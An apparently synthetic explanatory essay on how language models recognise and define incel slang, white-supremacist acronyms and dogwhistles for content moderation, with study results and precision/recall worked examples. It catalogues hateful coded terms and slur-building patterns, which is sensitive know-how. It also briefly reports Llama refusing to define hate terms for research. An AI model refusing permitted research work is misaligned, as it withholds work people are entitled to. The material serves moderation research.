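# How well language models know slurs and coded extremist vocabulary, and what their gaps do to content moderation

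## Slurs, coded terms and what a moderation model does with them

Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform keeps, hides or removes. Much of it depends on understanding slurs, ordinary insults, and community language that outsiders find hard to follow. Platforms now use large language models, programs trained on huge collections of text to predict the next word, for much of this reading. These models sometimes misjudge a post because they have never learned a word, take it in the wrong sense, or interpret the post correctly but misapply the rule.

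A post on Incels, an online forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates, reads "the movie is about normies roping and mentalcels going ER". In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3, one of Meta's models, put this into plain English. The model correctly translated "normies" as average people but got almost everything else wrong. In its version, average people in the film form romantic relationships while intellectually inclined, isolated individuals go through extreme distress or rage.

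In incel slang, "roping" means suicide, and "going ER" means committing a mass murder aimed at women, after Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in Isla Vista, California, in May 2014. *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities* (Klein and Golbeck, 2024) explains that the ending "-cel" marks an involuntary celibate and that the first half of the word often names the trait he blames for his celibacy. A "mentalcel" presumably blames his mental health. *Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum* (2023) lists "mentalcel" among the 25 most frequent coinages of its type.

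A moderator relying on Llama's translation would see a film about romance and anguish, and pass the post. One who knows the vocabulary would see suicide and massacre, but would still have to decide whether the post breaks a rule. Twitch's *Community Guidelines*, for example, forbid content that glorifies self-harm and, under a separate heading, content that glorifies mass violent acts or the people who commit them. A plain plot summary wouldn't glorify either, though a gleeful one might. The moderator would have reason to suspect glee, since Klein and Golbeck report that the community calls Rodger "Saint Elliot", and would want to read the rest of the thread to check.

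### The vocabulary

A *slur* is a word that demeans people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic, religious or sexual one. A mild example is a three-letter insult for immigrants that is also the ordinary word for a key-ring tag. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" on the basis of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or gender. People who share such a characteristic are a *protected group*. Platforms protect different groups. For example, Twitch's list includes veterans, but Meta's does not. Twitch's *Slurs Education Resource* also warns streamers that a word that wasn't a slur in the past may be one now.

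*Pejorative* is the wider term, for any word that expresses contempt, whoever the target is. "Cheapskate" is a pejorative and no slur.

A *cryptolect* is a community's in-group vocabulary, which marks membership and is hard for outsiders to follow. The incel cryptolect includes "gymcel", for an incel who copes by working out. De Kock and colleagues separate cryptolects from jargon, the technical language of a profession, and from slang, which tends to spread because outsiders find it useful. Cryptolect terms can also spread, however. In *The incel lexicon* (2021), Gothard, Dewhurst and colleagues describe incel vocabulary entering popular culture, with "Chad", the incels' name for a sexually successful man, now part of a widely shared meme. Cryptolects are also used for more than hate. Another post in the study by de Kock and colleagues advises the reader to exercise, or "gymcel", in order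 to "looksmaxx and healthmaxx". Llama 3.3 translated it correctly.

A *dogwhistle* has an innocent meaning for most people and a second, often hateful one for an in-group. For example, antisemites put three pairs of parentheses around a surname to mark the person as Jewish, but most readers would take them for a typing error. A *coded term*, such as a dogwhistle or the phrase "going ER", is any word, acronym, number or symbol whose intended meaning differs from its apparent one or is hidden from outsiders.

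Two other kinds of speech use offensive words but aren't hateful. Members of the targeted group use a *reclaimed slur* among themselves without contempt, as many gay people do with "queer". Twitch and Meta both allow this when the speaker's intention is clear, and Meta says it may remove the post when it isn't. *Counterspeech* is a reply that opposes hate, often by quoting or naming it: "Don't call her a [slur], she's done nothing to you." Filters can easily flag it by mistake because it contains the words they search for.

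### "Incel" and "bigot"

The woman who coined "incel" meant it kindly. Alana, who is publicly known only by her first name, started a support website for lonely people in 1997, while she was a student in Ottawa. She recalls in Love Not Anger's *The word “incel”* that she wanted a more neutral term than "lonely virgin" and chose "involuntary celibacy", for people of all genders and orientations. She first shortened it to "invcel" because DOS filenames allowed only eight characters, and someone on her mailing list later suggested that "incel" would be easier to pronounce. The Wordorigins entry *incel* (2026) traces the earliest known use to an article on her site from early 1999. In March 2007 Urban Dictionary still defined an incel simply as someone who is celibate and doesn't want to be.

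By then the community's forums were becoming exclusively male and drifting towards misogyny. In November 2017 Reddit banned the r/Incels board for inciting violence against women. Gothard and colleagues tracked the word "incels" on Twitter and found that it was not consistently among the million most common daily phrases until 23 April 2018, when a self-declared incel drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto and killed ten of them. Alana now thinks that reclaiming the neutral meaning would be "a hopeless cause".

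The word has since broadened again into a general insult. *“incel” meaning in All languages combined*, a page of Wiktionary data, lists a separate derogatory sense: a misogynistic man, with the implication that his misogyny puts partners off. Stoner (2025), in *Everyone Will Remember Jamie*, recounts the plot of the Netflix drama *Adolescence*, in which a 13-year-old boy asks out a classmate, who turns him down and calls him an incel online. People still use the older senses too, so a post that contains "incel" may come from a man describing himself, a journalist naming a subculture, or a teenager insulting someone.

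"Bigot" is an ordinary English pejorative for an intolerant person. No community uses it as code, and people often use it when they object to someone else's slur.

Neither "bigot" nor "incel" names a protected group under most policies. Meta's list covers race, caste, ethnic and national origin, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious illness, but not intolerance or lacking a partner. Its hate policy prohibits insults about character only when they target people on the basis of a listed characteristic, so it does not prohibit "you're a bigot" or, on the most natural reading, "what an incel". It does prohibit a post declaring that all followers of some religion are bigots, because that insults the character of a protected group. "Incel" is open to some argument, since people mostly say it of men and sex is on the list, but mocking one man's love life or his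 opinions about women is not the same as attacking him for being a man.

Twitch handles "incel" differently, through its harassment policy. In December 2020, its chief operating officer announced that using "simp", "incel" or "virgin" as an insult about someone's sexual activity would break the new policy, as PC Gamer's *Twitch outlaws 'simp' and 'incel' as sexually disparaging insults* reported. A spokesperson then clarified that Twitch would act against repeated, harassing use of the words, but not against the words on their own. The guidelines still prohibit repeatedly targeting a person with "sexually-focused terms". They give "virgin" as an example but do not mention "incel", so whoever applies them has to infer that it is covered. YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* similarly prohibit prolonged insults based on someone's intrinsic attributes.

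Twitch will probably allow a single "ok incel" in a chat, but not the twentieth one sent to the same streamer. The word means the same thing in both cases, so a dictionary cannot distinguish them.

### From post to label

De Kock and colleagues note that moderation systems often use language models, and that Google's documentation recommends its Gemini models for this. In the simplest arrangement, the operator writes a prompt containing the policy, the post (perhaps with the messages before it), and an instruction to answer with a label such as "violates" or "allowed". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token, and then generates the label. Some operators instead use the probability of "violates" as a score, and software removes the post or sends it to a person if the score is above a chosen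 threshold. This is called *zero-shot* classification if the prompt has no worked examples and the model has had no further training for the task.

The other common method fine-tunes a smaller model on thousands of posts that people have labelled. The model isn't given the policy text with each post, so it has to learn the rule from the labels. If the platform rewrites its policy, people have to label posts again.

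A prompted model can also explain its label in a sentence or two. This rationale often shows how the model interpreted a word. It is weaker evidence of why the model chose the label, because the model generates both by the same process, and a rationale that comes after the label cannot have influenced it.

Unless the operator adds a glossary, the model has only its training and the surrounding text to help it interpret a coded term such as "roping". The platform's policy is little help. Meta defines slurs without listing them, and Twitch keeps its list of prohibited slurs private to avoid helping people evade it.

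To reach the right decision for the right reason, a model must correctly identify the term's possible meanings, the meaning the writer intended, and the moderation rule that applies. It can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right.

A model has a *knowledge gap* when it lacks the relevant meaning of a term and cannot produce it when asked. "Roping", for example, can mean lassoing a calf or, in incel slang, suicide. Llama translated it as "forming romantic relationships", which is neither. This suggests that the model did not have the incel sense at all, although one bad translation can't prove it.

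Even a model that has learned every meaning of a term must still determine which one a post uses. "Apache", for example, can refer to a transphobic meme, but when de Kock and colleagues collected ten forum posts containing the word, all ten were about helicopters. A model that had learned the meme and applied that meaning to every post would have misread all ten, despite having more information about the word than a model that had not learned it.

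A model may also misapply the rule. It may understand "what an incel" exactly as the writer meant it and still label it hate speech under Meta's policy, because the remark is contemptuous, as hate speech is. Choosing the wrong sense and misapplying the rule are both *reasoning failures*, because the model knows what the term means but then makes a mistake.

A reader cannot tell from the label alone which of these has happened, or whether any of them has. Llama's garbled version of the film post would lead to "allowed", which is the correct label if the writer was only summarising a plot.

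### Counting the errors

Most evaluations still count labels because they are easy to count. A *false negative* is a violating post that the model passes, and a *false positive* is a permitted post that it flags. Suppose a model checks 1,000 posts, of which 50 break the rules, and flags 60, 40 of them correctly. It has produced 20 false positives and 10 false negatives.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
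| 50 violating posts | 40 | 10 (false negatives) |
| 950 permitted posts | 20 (false positives) | 930 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 40/60, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of violations that the model flags: 40/50, or 80%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1=\frac{2\times \text{precision}\times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

which comes to 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything. That would give it perfect recall, 5% precision and an F1 of about 0.10. Plain accuracy is much easier to fool. This model labels 97% of posts correctly, but one that never flagged anything would manage 95%.

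Now suppose that eight of the ten missed posts used coded terms, and the operator adds a line to the prompt about watching for extremist vocabulary. The model catches all eight but also flags 22 more harmless posts, including some gym advice. Recall rises to 96%, precision falls to 53%, and F1 falls to 0.69. F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, so a platform that worries about missing a threat of mass murder may accept the extra false alarms despite the lower score. De Kock and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in the related task of picking out in-group words, where adding example posts to the prompt raised recall for most models and lowered precision.

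Precision also depends on how common violations are. If the original model made errors at the same rates on a platform where 5 posts in 1,000 break the rules instead of 50, it would catch 4 of the 5 and wrongly flag about 21 harmless posts, so its precision would drop from 67% to 16%. A test set with a high proportion of hateful posts will therefore make a model look more precise than it would be on a platform where nearly all posts are harmless.

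## How extremist vocabulary hides its meaning

A newcomer to an incel forum can work out many of its words from their parts. Acronyms contain far fewer clues, and an ordinary word with a hidden meaning may not look like code.

### Words built from parts

Klein and Golbeck point out that blends, which join parts of other words, can produce new endings, as "Watergate" gave English "-gate". Incels build a large part of their vocabulary from "-cel" and a few other pieces:

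| Piece | Rough meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| -cel | an incel of the kind that the first half names | "wristcel", who blames his thin wrists |
| -maxx | to improve something as far as possible, usually to attract women | "statusmaxx" |
| -mog | to outdo another man in something | "heightmog" |
| -pill | a supposed truth about the world, after the pills in *The Matrix* | "blackpill", the belief that an incel can't improve his lot |
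| -oid | likens people to something not quite human | "femoid", a woman |

Llama 3.3 correctly translated "gymcel". "Gym" is an ordinary word and "-cel" comes from "incel", so a gymcel is probably an incel who has something to do with a gym. A wristcel blames his wrists, so a gymcel could blame the gym, but Klein and Golbeck note that the first half can also name something the man does to cope. The second reading is the better guess because the writer of the post containing the word uses it as a verb, for something the reader should do to improve his looks and health, and at a gym that means exercise.

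A reader can guess roughly what a term means while misunderstanding its parts. De Kock and colleagues found that Llama sometimes connects "-cel" with "excelling". This mistake would do little harm with "gymcel", since someone who excels at the gym also exercises, but it would lead the model to read "wristcel" as a man with excellent wrists.

Other compounds require outside knowledge. To be "deppmogged" is to be outclassed by Johnny Depp. A "burgercel" is an American incel, and incels use other foods in the same way to make racist names for Asian and Latino men. Bogetić, in *Race and the language of incels*, examined 30 randomly chosen threads from the forum incels.is, about 29,000 words, and found 56 terms for people of a particular race or ethnicity, 44 of them coined by incels. Nearly all the coinages drew on personal names, food, skin colour, or genes and animal breeding. "Chadpreet",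 for example, joins "Chad" to a common ending of Sikh names, and means an Indian Chad. A reader who knows the stereotype can often decode such a word, though Bogetić could not always tell why incels had picked a particular name.

### The incel lexicons

Researchers have compiled several lists of incel vocabulary, and the sizes vary enormously. Gothard and colleagues ended up with 22 terms. They ranked every word by frequency in 3.6 million comments from three incel boards on Reddit, and again in 2.1 million random Reddit comments. They then scored each word by how much it contributed to the difference between the two rankings, which is proportional to

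$$\left|\frac{1}{r_{\text{incel}}^{1/3}}-\frac{1}{r_{\text{random}}^{1/3}}\right|^{3/4}$$

where $r$ is the word's rank, with 1 for the most frequent. "Foids", short for "femoids", was in 40,759th place in the random comments and 329th on the incel boards. "Women" moved only from 516th to 27th. Yet "women" gets the higher score, 0.31 against 0.20, because the formula still gives a good deal of weight to common words. Eight of the 22 terms are therefore ordinary English, including "ugly" and "personality". The list shows what incels talk about as well as which words they have invented.

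Klein and Golbeck wanted only the words that distinguish incels from other groups. They searched 9.2 million posts from five communities, written between 2016 and 2023, for unusually prevalent words and word parts, and discarded those that were common elsewhere. They excluded even "redpilled", because other anti-feminist communities use it too. They defined the remaining 64 items based on how people used them, and judged 46 dehumanising, 17 racist and 17 misogynistic, with some in more than one category.

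*Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum* reports the largest figure, over 1,500 distinct words containing "cel" in 6.2 million comments on incels.is. Many of these words name types of incel. De Kock and colleagues cite this as a count of words with the suffix "-cel", which is slightly too strong because the count also includes "incelistan" and perhaps ordinary words such as "cancel".

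The same study started with a general list of terms for groups of people and added the forum's own terms, which raised the number of mentions it found from 6.5 million to 8.9 million. A search using only the general list would have missed more than a quarter of them.

De Kock and colleagues compared the vocabulary of an incel forum with that of Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. Software picked out 3,050 candidate words from each forum. An expert on each community then judged whether seeing someone use each word in a neutral setting would make the expert more likely to think that person was a member. The experts accepted 1,401 incel words but only 399 from Stormfront. Of the accepted incel words, 570 contain "pill", "mog", "maxx", "cel", "chad", "cuck" or "oid". Only one expert judged each full list, so the totals depend on that person's judgement, but the gap between the forums is large.

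Klein and Golbeck's list includes building blocks, while de Kock and colleagues count finished words, which forum members can keep making indefinitely. A moderator would probably learn more per hour from the building blocks. But 831 of the 1,401 words contain none of the seven common pieces. Although some of these will have other recognisable parts, a reader has to learn many of them one at a time.

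### Acronyms, numbers and symbols

In a Stormfront post that de Kock and colleagues gave to Llama, the writer opens with "Kigy", asks for a Klan to call home, and signs off with "KLASP". Since the writer wants to join the Ku Klux Klan, a reader can infer that the sign-off may well be a motto and that the K may stand for something to do with the Klan, but each of the other letters could begin thousands of words. Llama suggested "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", which fits the letters and sounds like a motto, but the real expansion is "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle".

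Nothing in the post favours one over the other. A reader can check a guess at "gymcel" against the word's parts and the sentence, but here the wrong answer fits both. More posts may not help, since people who share an acronym seldom need to spell it out. De Kock and colleagues suspect this is why giving Llama ten example posts instead of one helped a good deal with incel terms but little with Stormfront's. Llama did correctly expand "Kigy" as "Klansman I Greet You", but that is no easier to guess, so the expansion was presumably in its training data.

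The mistake hardly matters in this post, which also contains the word "Klan", but it would matter more if the acronym stood alone. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "WPWW", for "White Pride World Wide", and notes that Wikipedia does not define many abbreviations of this kind. A moderator who knows a term is coded may still have trouble looking it up.

Some number codes replace letters with their positions in the alphabet. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, explain that "161" stands for "AFA", or Anti-Fascist Action. Similarly, the neo-Nazi code "88" stands for "HH", or "Heil Hitler". Decoding the numbers gives only the initials, and as with KLASP, the reader must still know what they stand for. Other numbers, such as "420" for cannabis, follow no rule, so a reader can't work out their meaning from the digits.

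The triple parentheses around a Jewish surname are also pure convention, so readers have to learn what they mean. They look odd, though, so readers who know the convention will usually notice them.

### Ordinary words with a second sense

An ordinary word such as "cosmopolitan" can have a coded meaning. In a 2019 speech, the US senator Josh Hawley attacked a "cosmopolitan elite" and called for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses the speech to explain how a dogwhistle works. Most listeners take the word to mean worldly or well-travelled people. Others know that antisemites use it for Jews, and combine that knowledge with what they infer about the speaker. If anyone objects, the speaker can say he meant only the first sense.

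Readers often can't tell from one sentence which sense a speaker intends. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that innocent uses may outnumber coded ones for most terms in their glossary. "Bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" can both be antisemitic code, but a moderator who flagged every post about interest rates would almost always be wrong.

The setting sometimes makes it easy to tell which meaning a word has. Bogetić found that incels often drop the "-cel" from their food words and call a person "a curry" or "a rice". In the threads she studied, these words never referred to actual food, though on a recipe site they nearly always would. Tone can matter too. Wei and colleagues describe a Chinese phrase meaning "little fairy", once a compliment to beautiful women, that people now widely use online as a misogynistic insult.

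### Dogwhistles that change the message

Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 dogwhistles, mostly from the United States, and classified each in three ways, including by register and persona. *Register* separates formal language used offline, such as by politicians (193 terms), from informal language used online (147). *Persona* is the identity that the speaker signals to the in-group. The most common personas are racist (76 terms), transphobic (73), antisemitic (73) and white supremacist (48), although these groups overlap in real life.

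The third is whether the term changes what the sentence means. A Type I dogwhistle only signals who is speaking. "Wonder-working power", for example, identifies a speaker as an evangelical Christian to others who recognise the phrase. It isn't hateful, and it doesn't change the meaning of the rest of the sentence. Some opponents of transgender rights use a row of coloured hearts, borrowed from the women's suffrage movement, in the same way. A Type II dogwhistle also adds to the message. If a reader replaces "cosmopolitan" with "Jewish" in Hawley's phrase, the sentence becomes a demand to end something Jewish.

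By the glossary's count, 87 of its 340 terms are Type I and 253 are Type II. Of the Type II terms, 135 stand for a group of people. Some rely on a stereotype, as "cosmopolitan" does, and others use a well-known person to represent the group, as antisemites do with George Soros. A few are arbitrary, such as the names of technology companies that white supremacists on the message board 4chan used in place of slurs. Most of the remaining Type II terms name policies, values or other ideas. Mendelsohn and colleagues classify one of these, "sex-based rights", as formal, transphobic and the name of a value.

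The distinction between types matters for moderation because most hate speech rules concern what a post says about a group. "Good morning" followed by the coloured hearts may reveal something about the writer but doesn't attack anyone, whereas a Type II term can turn an apparently harmless sentence into an attack.

The glossary treats every term as either a dogwhistle or not, which Mendelsohn and colleagues admit is too simple. Some terms are much better established than others, and some are easier for outsiders to recognise. The researchers are also outsiders to nearly all the groups whose language they describe, and insiders have little reason to correct them.

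### Eleven ways to encode a meaning

Firoozfar and colleagues classify coded language by how people recover its meaning, leaving aside what it is about and why anyone uses it. They began with earlier taxonomies and linguistic theory, tested the categories on 300 posts, and revised them until another 300 posts required no new top-level class. The result has 11 classes and 33 sub-classes. Many of their examples concern sex, drugs or self-harm, but the classes also fit hateful vocabulary. Seven are especially useful for it:

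| Class | What the reader needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Morpho-lexical encoding | the parts and how they combine | "gymcel" |
| Formal compression | the full phrase | "KLASP" |
| Formal encoding systems | the rule that reverses the code | "88" |
| Conventional sign reassignment | the second meaning | "cosmopolitan", triple parentheses |
| Metaphorical and metonymic encoding | the association | a food standing for a nationality |
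| Phonetic substitution | the sound | "see Kyle" for "Sieg Heil" |
| Pictorial and symbolic encoding | what the picture shows, or its name | a juice emoji for "Jews" |

The other four are respelling, nicknames for particular people or organisations, indirect description, and switching to another language or script. Respelling is also common in abuse, but it disguises a word the reader may already know rather than introducing a new one.

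An expression can belong to several classes. "161", for example, is both a number code and an acronym. Firoozfar and colleagues found 1,737 coded expressions in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and 257 of them (14.8%) combined two or more classes. Because the researchers deliberately included many posts with likely coded terms, these figures don't show how common coded language is on either platform.

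Assigning the classes takes some judgement. Two trained annotators did so with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wei and colleagues sorted hateful posts by rhetorical device. Their three annotators reached a kappa of only 0.43 on a test of 200 Chinese posts, using a longer list of categories than the final six, which were abbreviation, metaphor, irony, pun, idiom and argot. The scores aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different texts and different versions of kappa, but devices such as irony do seem harder to identify consistently than acronyms.

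The mechanism can't tell a moderator whether a post is hateful: "161" and "88" use the same one, and the first belongs to anti-fascists.

### Why the vocabulary keeps changing

A dogwhistle stops working when too many people understand it, as happened with the name Willie Horton. In 1988 a television advertisement supporting George Bush's presidential campaign featured Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed rape while on temporary release. The advertisement appealed strongly to white voters, but critics soon called it racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the speakers who mentioned Horton in Congress in 1988 were on average extremely conservative. Those who mentioned him soon afterwards were much more liberal, presumably because mainly critics were now bringing him up.

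Ordinary phrases can also acquire a second meaning. Speakers who used "property rights" became steadily more conservative from the 1960s, while those who used "welfare reform" showed no such shift until the 1990s. Mendelsohn and colleagues take this as a sign that the phrases became dogwhistles at different times. The evidence is indirect because their search counted every use of a phrase, including innocent ones. Still, readers may need to know when a text was written to interpret such phrases.

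Online moderation gives extremists another reason to disguise their vocabulary. Firoozfar and colleagues note that users replace codewords once others recognise them, so a detector that relies on a fixed list becomes outdated.

Klein and Golbeck argue that incels also invent words because coining one shows that a man belongs and earns him recognition he lacks offline. They quote an exchange in which one user complains that the forum has no proper name for Latino incels. Two others reply with several suggestions, mostly foods with "-cel" on the end, and another says he prefers the existing slurs. One exchange is weak evidence of a motive, but it does show users inventing words as a group. Users also base words on events. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, one user turned the town's name into a new "-cel" word.

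Much of the core vocabulary has still lasted. Gothard and colleagues tracked their terms across the three Reddit boards as users moved to a new one after each ban. They found that "chad", "cope" and "normies" kept a fairly steady share of the conversation, while the share for "foid" grew from May 2018 before levelling off.

The difference may lie in what the words are for. De Kock and colleagues think incel language serves more to show membership than to conceal meaning. If so, incels can keep using a word after outsiders learn it, as they did with "Chad" after it became a popular meme, whereas a politician gains little from a dogwhistle that everyone understands. An old incel glossary will therefore still explain many common words. It will help least with recent coinages and with codes that people dropped because somebody published a glossary.

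## What language models can define and recognise

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows a term is to ask what the term means, though the answer depends a good deal on how one asks.

### GPT-3 and the word "secretly"

In 2023 Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on their glossary of dogwhistles. They asked it to complete sentences such as "'cosmopolitan' means". Some terms have several forms, such as an emoji and its description in words, so the test had 480 variants. They put each variant into 12 prompts, which opened with one of five definitions of "dogwhistle" or with none, and used either "means" or "secretly means" after the term. One of the researchers read all 5,760 answers and judged whether each contained the covert meaning.

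| Share of answers with the covert meaning | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of "dogwhistle" | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

The 8.5% figure is a poor measure of GPT-3's ignorance. Most people who ask what "cosmopolitan" means want to hear "worldly", and the bare prompt gave GPT-3 no reason to answer differently. The definition of "dogwhistle" and the cue contained no information about any particular term, so when they helped, GPT-3 had either learned the meaning already or guessed it. Many of the terms are code for Jewish, Black or transgender people, so a model that had just read the definition could name the right group by chance. Every term in the test was a dogwhistle, so the test would not have penalised a model that also read sinister meanings into innocent terms.

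GPT-3 gave the covert meaning at least once for 80.3% of the terms, so, lucky guesses aside, it had learned something about their hidden sense. But it had at least 12 attempts at each term, whereas a moderation system usually makes only one, so this figure shouldn't be read as a success rate. Even with both kinds of help, GPT-3 missed the covert meaning in almost half its answers. The remaining fifth of the terms are the best candidates for knowledge gaps, since GPT-3 never gave their covert meaning with any prompt.

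Across all the prompts, GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 56.0% of its answers about formal terms, the kind politicians use, and in 29.4% of its answers about online terms. Adding "secretly" to the prompt could help a lot with formal terms but made little difference with online ones. A hint can only bring out what a model has learned, so GPT-3 had probably never learned many of the online meanings.

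The model did well on phrases such as "inner city", "thug" and "war on drugs", whose racist use outsiders often discuss. It failed on the spiderweb and cherry emojis that some opponents of transgender rights use, on "Skype" and "Yahoo", which 4chan users substituted for slurs, and on recent coinages. It also failed on a few formal terms, including "poisoning the well", an antisemitic dogwhistle that most people use innocently to describe a debating trick.

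The results also differed by the group targeted. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 53% of answers about racist terms and 46% of answers about antisemitic terms, but only 23% of answers about transphobic terms. A platform that relied on GPT-3 would have protected some groups much better than others, and an average over the whole glossary would not have shown this difference.

### Recalling terms and finding them in a sentence

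Mendelsohn and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They gave GPT-3 a definition of "dogwhistle" and asked for examples, using 51 differently worded requests. Some asked for dogwhistles in general, and others for ones used by or targeting a particular group. Across all its answers, GPT-3 listed 153 of the glossary's 340 terms, or 45%. It listed 69.4% of the formal terms but 12.9% of the online ones. The only symbol it listed from the glossary was the triple parentheses.

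The researchers checked the terms that GPT-3 listed most often and accepted about two thirds of them as dogwhistles. The share ranged from 50% when they asked for transphobic dogwhistles to 91% when they asked for dogwhistles in general. The rejected terms included openly stated conspiracy theories and phrases like "I'm not racist but...", which may come before a dogwhistle but isn't one. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because GPT-3 also listed plausible terms that weren't in the glossary.

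Listing terms is harder than explaining them, for both models and people. GPT-3 explained 80.3% of the glossary's terms at least once but listed only 45%, so a term's absence from the lists is weak evidence that the model couldn't explain it. Moderation mostly requires a model to explain terms that already appear in a post. Lists are more useful to researchers who want candidate terms to check for a glossary.

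A moderator's task is closer to a small trial that the same researchers ran with GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. They gave it five real messages and asked it to identify the dogwhistle in each:

| Dogwhistle in the message | Found the term | Explained the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "cosmopolitan elite" | yes | yes |
| "inner cities" | yes | yes |
| a hashtag supporting J. K. Rowling | no | yes |
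| the coloured hearts | yes | no |
| "see Kyle" | no | no |

GPT-4 correctly linked the hearts to the women's suffrage movement but missed that opponents of transgender rights had borrowed its colours. It wrongly linked "see Kyle", which sounds like "Sieg Heil", to a white-power hand sign. It still classified the message as white supremacist, so a moderation system using this answer could have removed the post for a false reason. Five messages are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the prompt stated that each one contained a dogwhistle.

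### Spotting the words of two forums

De Kock and colleagues ran a much larger test with the vocabulary of Incels and Stormfront. They used the 3,050 candidate words from each forum that their experts had sorted. The researchers tested seven models with prompts alone: two versions each of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, plus Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. (They also trained a smaller classifier further on the forums' posts.)

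The researchers set three tasks. In classification, the model decided whether a given word was in-group language. In retrieval, it read a post containing the word and listed every in-group word it could find, but the researchers scored only the word they had chosen for that post. If that word was "permeated", which is ordinary English, the model lost credit for listing it. In decoding, the model had to define words known to be in-group language. Only Llama 3.3, the larger Llama model, did this task.

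The researchers also varied how much information the prompt included. The shortest version explained in-group language in general terms and didn't name the forum. The next gave full instructions, including the forum's name and ideology. The third added one forum post containing the word, and the fourth added ten. The retrieval task used only the first two versions, because the model had to find the word in a post itself.

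Llama 3.3 had the best classification scores on both forums, with an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Full instructions raised F1 by about 10% over the shortest prompt. The 570 incel words containing one of the seven common word parts, such as "cel", were easier to spot, and the best F1 for Incels fell to 71.0% when the researchers left them out.

Stormfront's lower scores don't establish that its words are harder to recognise, because 13% of its candidates were in-group words, against nearly half of the Incels candidates. A program that answered "yes" to every word would therefore have an F1 of 23% on Stormfront and 63% on Incels. De Kock and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance probably affected the results.

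The effect could be large. Suppose a model had 80% precision and 80% recall on the Incels list. It would find 80% of the in-group words and wrongly accept 17% of the others. With the same error rates on the Stormfront list, it would find 319 of the 399 in-group words and wrongly accept about 450 of the other 2,651. Its precision would drop to 41% and its F1 to about 55%, well below Llama 3.3's actual 64.4%. The real precision and recall may have been different, but a 15-point gap in F1 could easily arise even if a model recognised the words equally well on both lists.

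The instructions may also have favoured Incels. They listed the same sample words for both forums, including the incel terms "foids" and "mogging".

The researchers had expected retrieval to be harder, but it produced similar scores. However, the two tasks' results for a word matched in only 71% of cases for Incels and 79% for Stormfront. Whether a model classifies a word as in-group language can therefore depend on whether it is given the word alone or in a sentence.

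### Defining them

The definitions give better evidence of a difference between the forums. Llama 3.3 defined 300 words from each forum at each of the four levels of help, for a total of 2,400 definitions. Experts graded them as correct, partly correct or incorrect, without knowing which prompt produced each one.

With the shortest prompt, 44.7% of the definitions for Incels were correct. One example post helped only a little more than the instructions did, but ten posts raised the figure to 90.3%. For Stormfront, the first post helped a lot and the other nine added little, and Llama reached 73.5% with all ten.

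The Incels figures reflect how much context Llama was given as well as what it had learned in training. The shortest prompt described the word only as in-group language from an online conversation. Even an expert on incels might struggle to define "cope" without knowing where it came from, so 44.7% probably understates what Llama had learned. With ten posts, Llama could work out many meanings it had never learned, so 90.3% overstates it. A moderation model usually sees one post and perhaps the thread around it, so the context it has falls somewhere between those two prompts.

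To explain why Llama did better on Incels than on Stormfront, De Kock and colleagues point to Stormfront's acronyms and symbols, which are seldom clear even with extra posts, and to incels being more interested in showing that they belong than in hiding what they mean. The seven common word pieces made incel words easier to spot, but they don't explain the difference, because Llama defined the words that lacked them about as well as the rest. Someone who sees "-cel" can tell that a word is probably incel slang without knowing which kind of incel it means.

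Llama sometimes did worse with a single example post than with none, because it fitted its definition too closely to that post. Words that also have an ordinary meaning were harder to define when there was little context, even though every prompt said that the word was in-group language. In a few cases Llama refused to define a term because it was hate speech, mostly with the shortest prompt, which did not mention that the definitions were for research. Llama may have recognised the terms it refused to define, so these refusals are not evidence that it didn't know them.

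These results probably understate what current models can do. The seven models date from around 2024, and the larger ones generally did better than smaller ones in the same family. GPT-3 is even older, and its scores are mainly of historical interest. The difficulty with acronyms is more likely to persist, because even a more capable model can't work out what an acronym stands for if it has never read the phrase.

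### Newer models on whole posts

Firoozfar and colleagues tested three models from 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The models had to decide whether each of the researchers' 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky contained coded language and, if so, copy out the coded words. Of these posts, 44.8% contained coded language. Every prompt included four worked examples. Some prompts also described ways of encoding a meaning, using either the researchers' own 11 classes or one of four earlier schemes.

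| Model | Coded posts noticed | Noticed, with the 11 classes | Coded expressions located | Located, with the 11 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 77% | 48% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 80% | 62% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 73% | 53% | 59% |

Without the classes, the models missed between 28% and 40% of the coded posts. They were even worse at locating the coded expressions, although the researchers accepted rough matches. With the classes, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 0.84 for labelling posts, averaged over coded and uncoded posts, but only 0.66 for locating the expressions.

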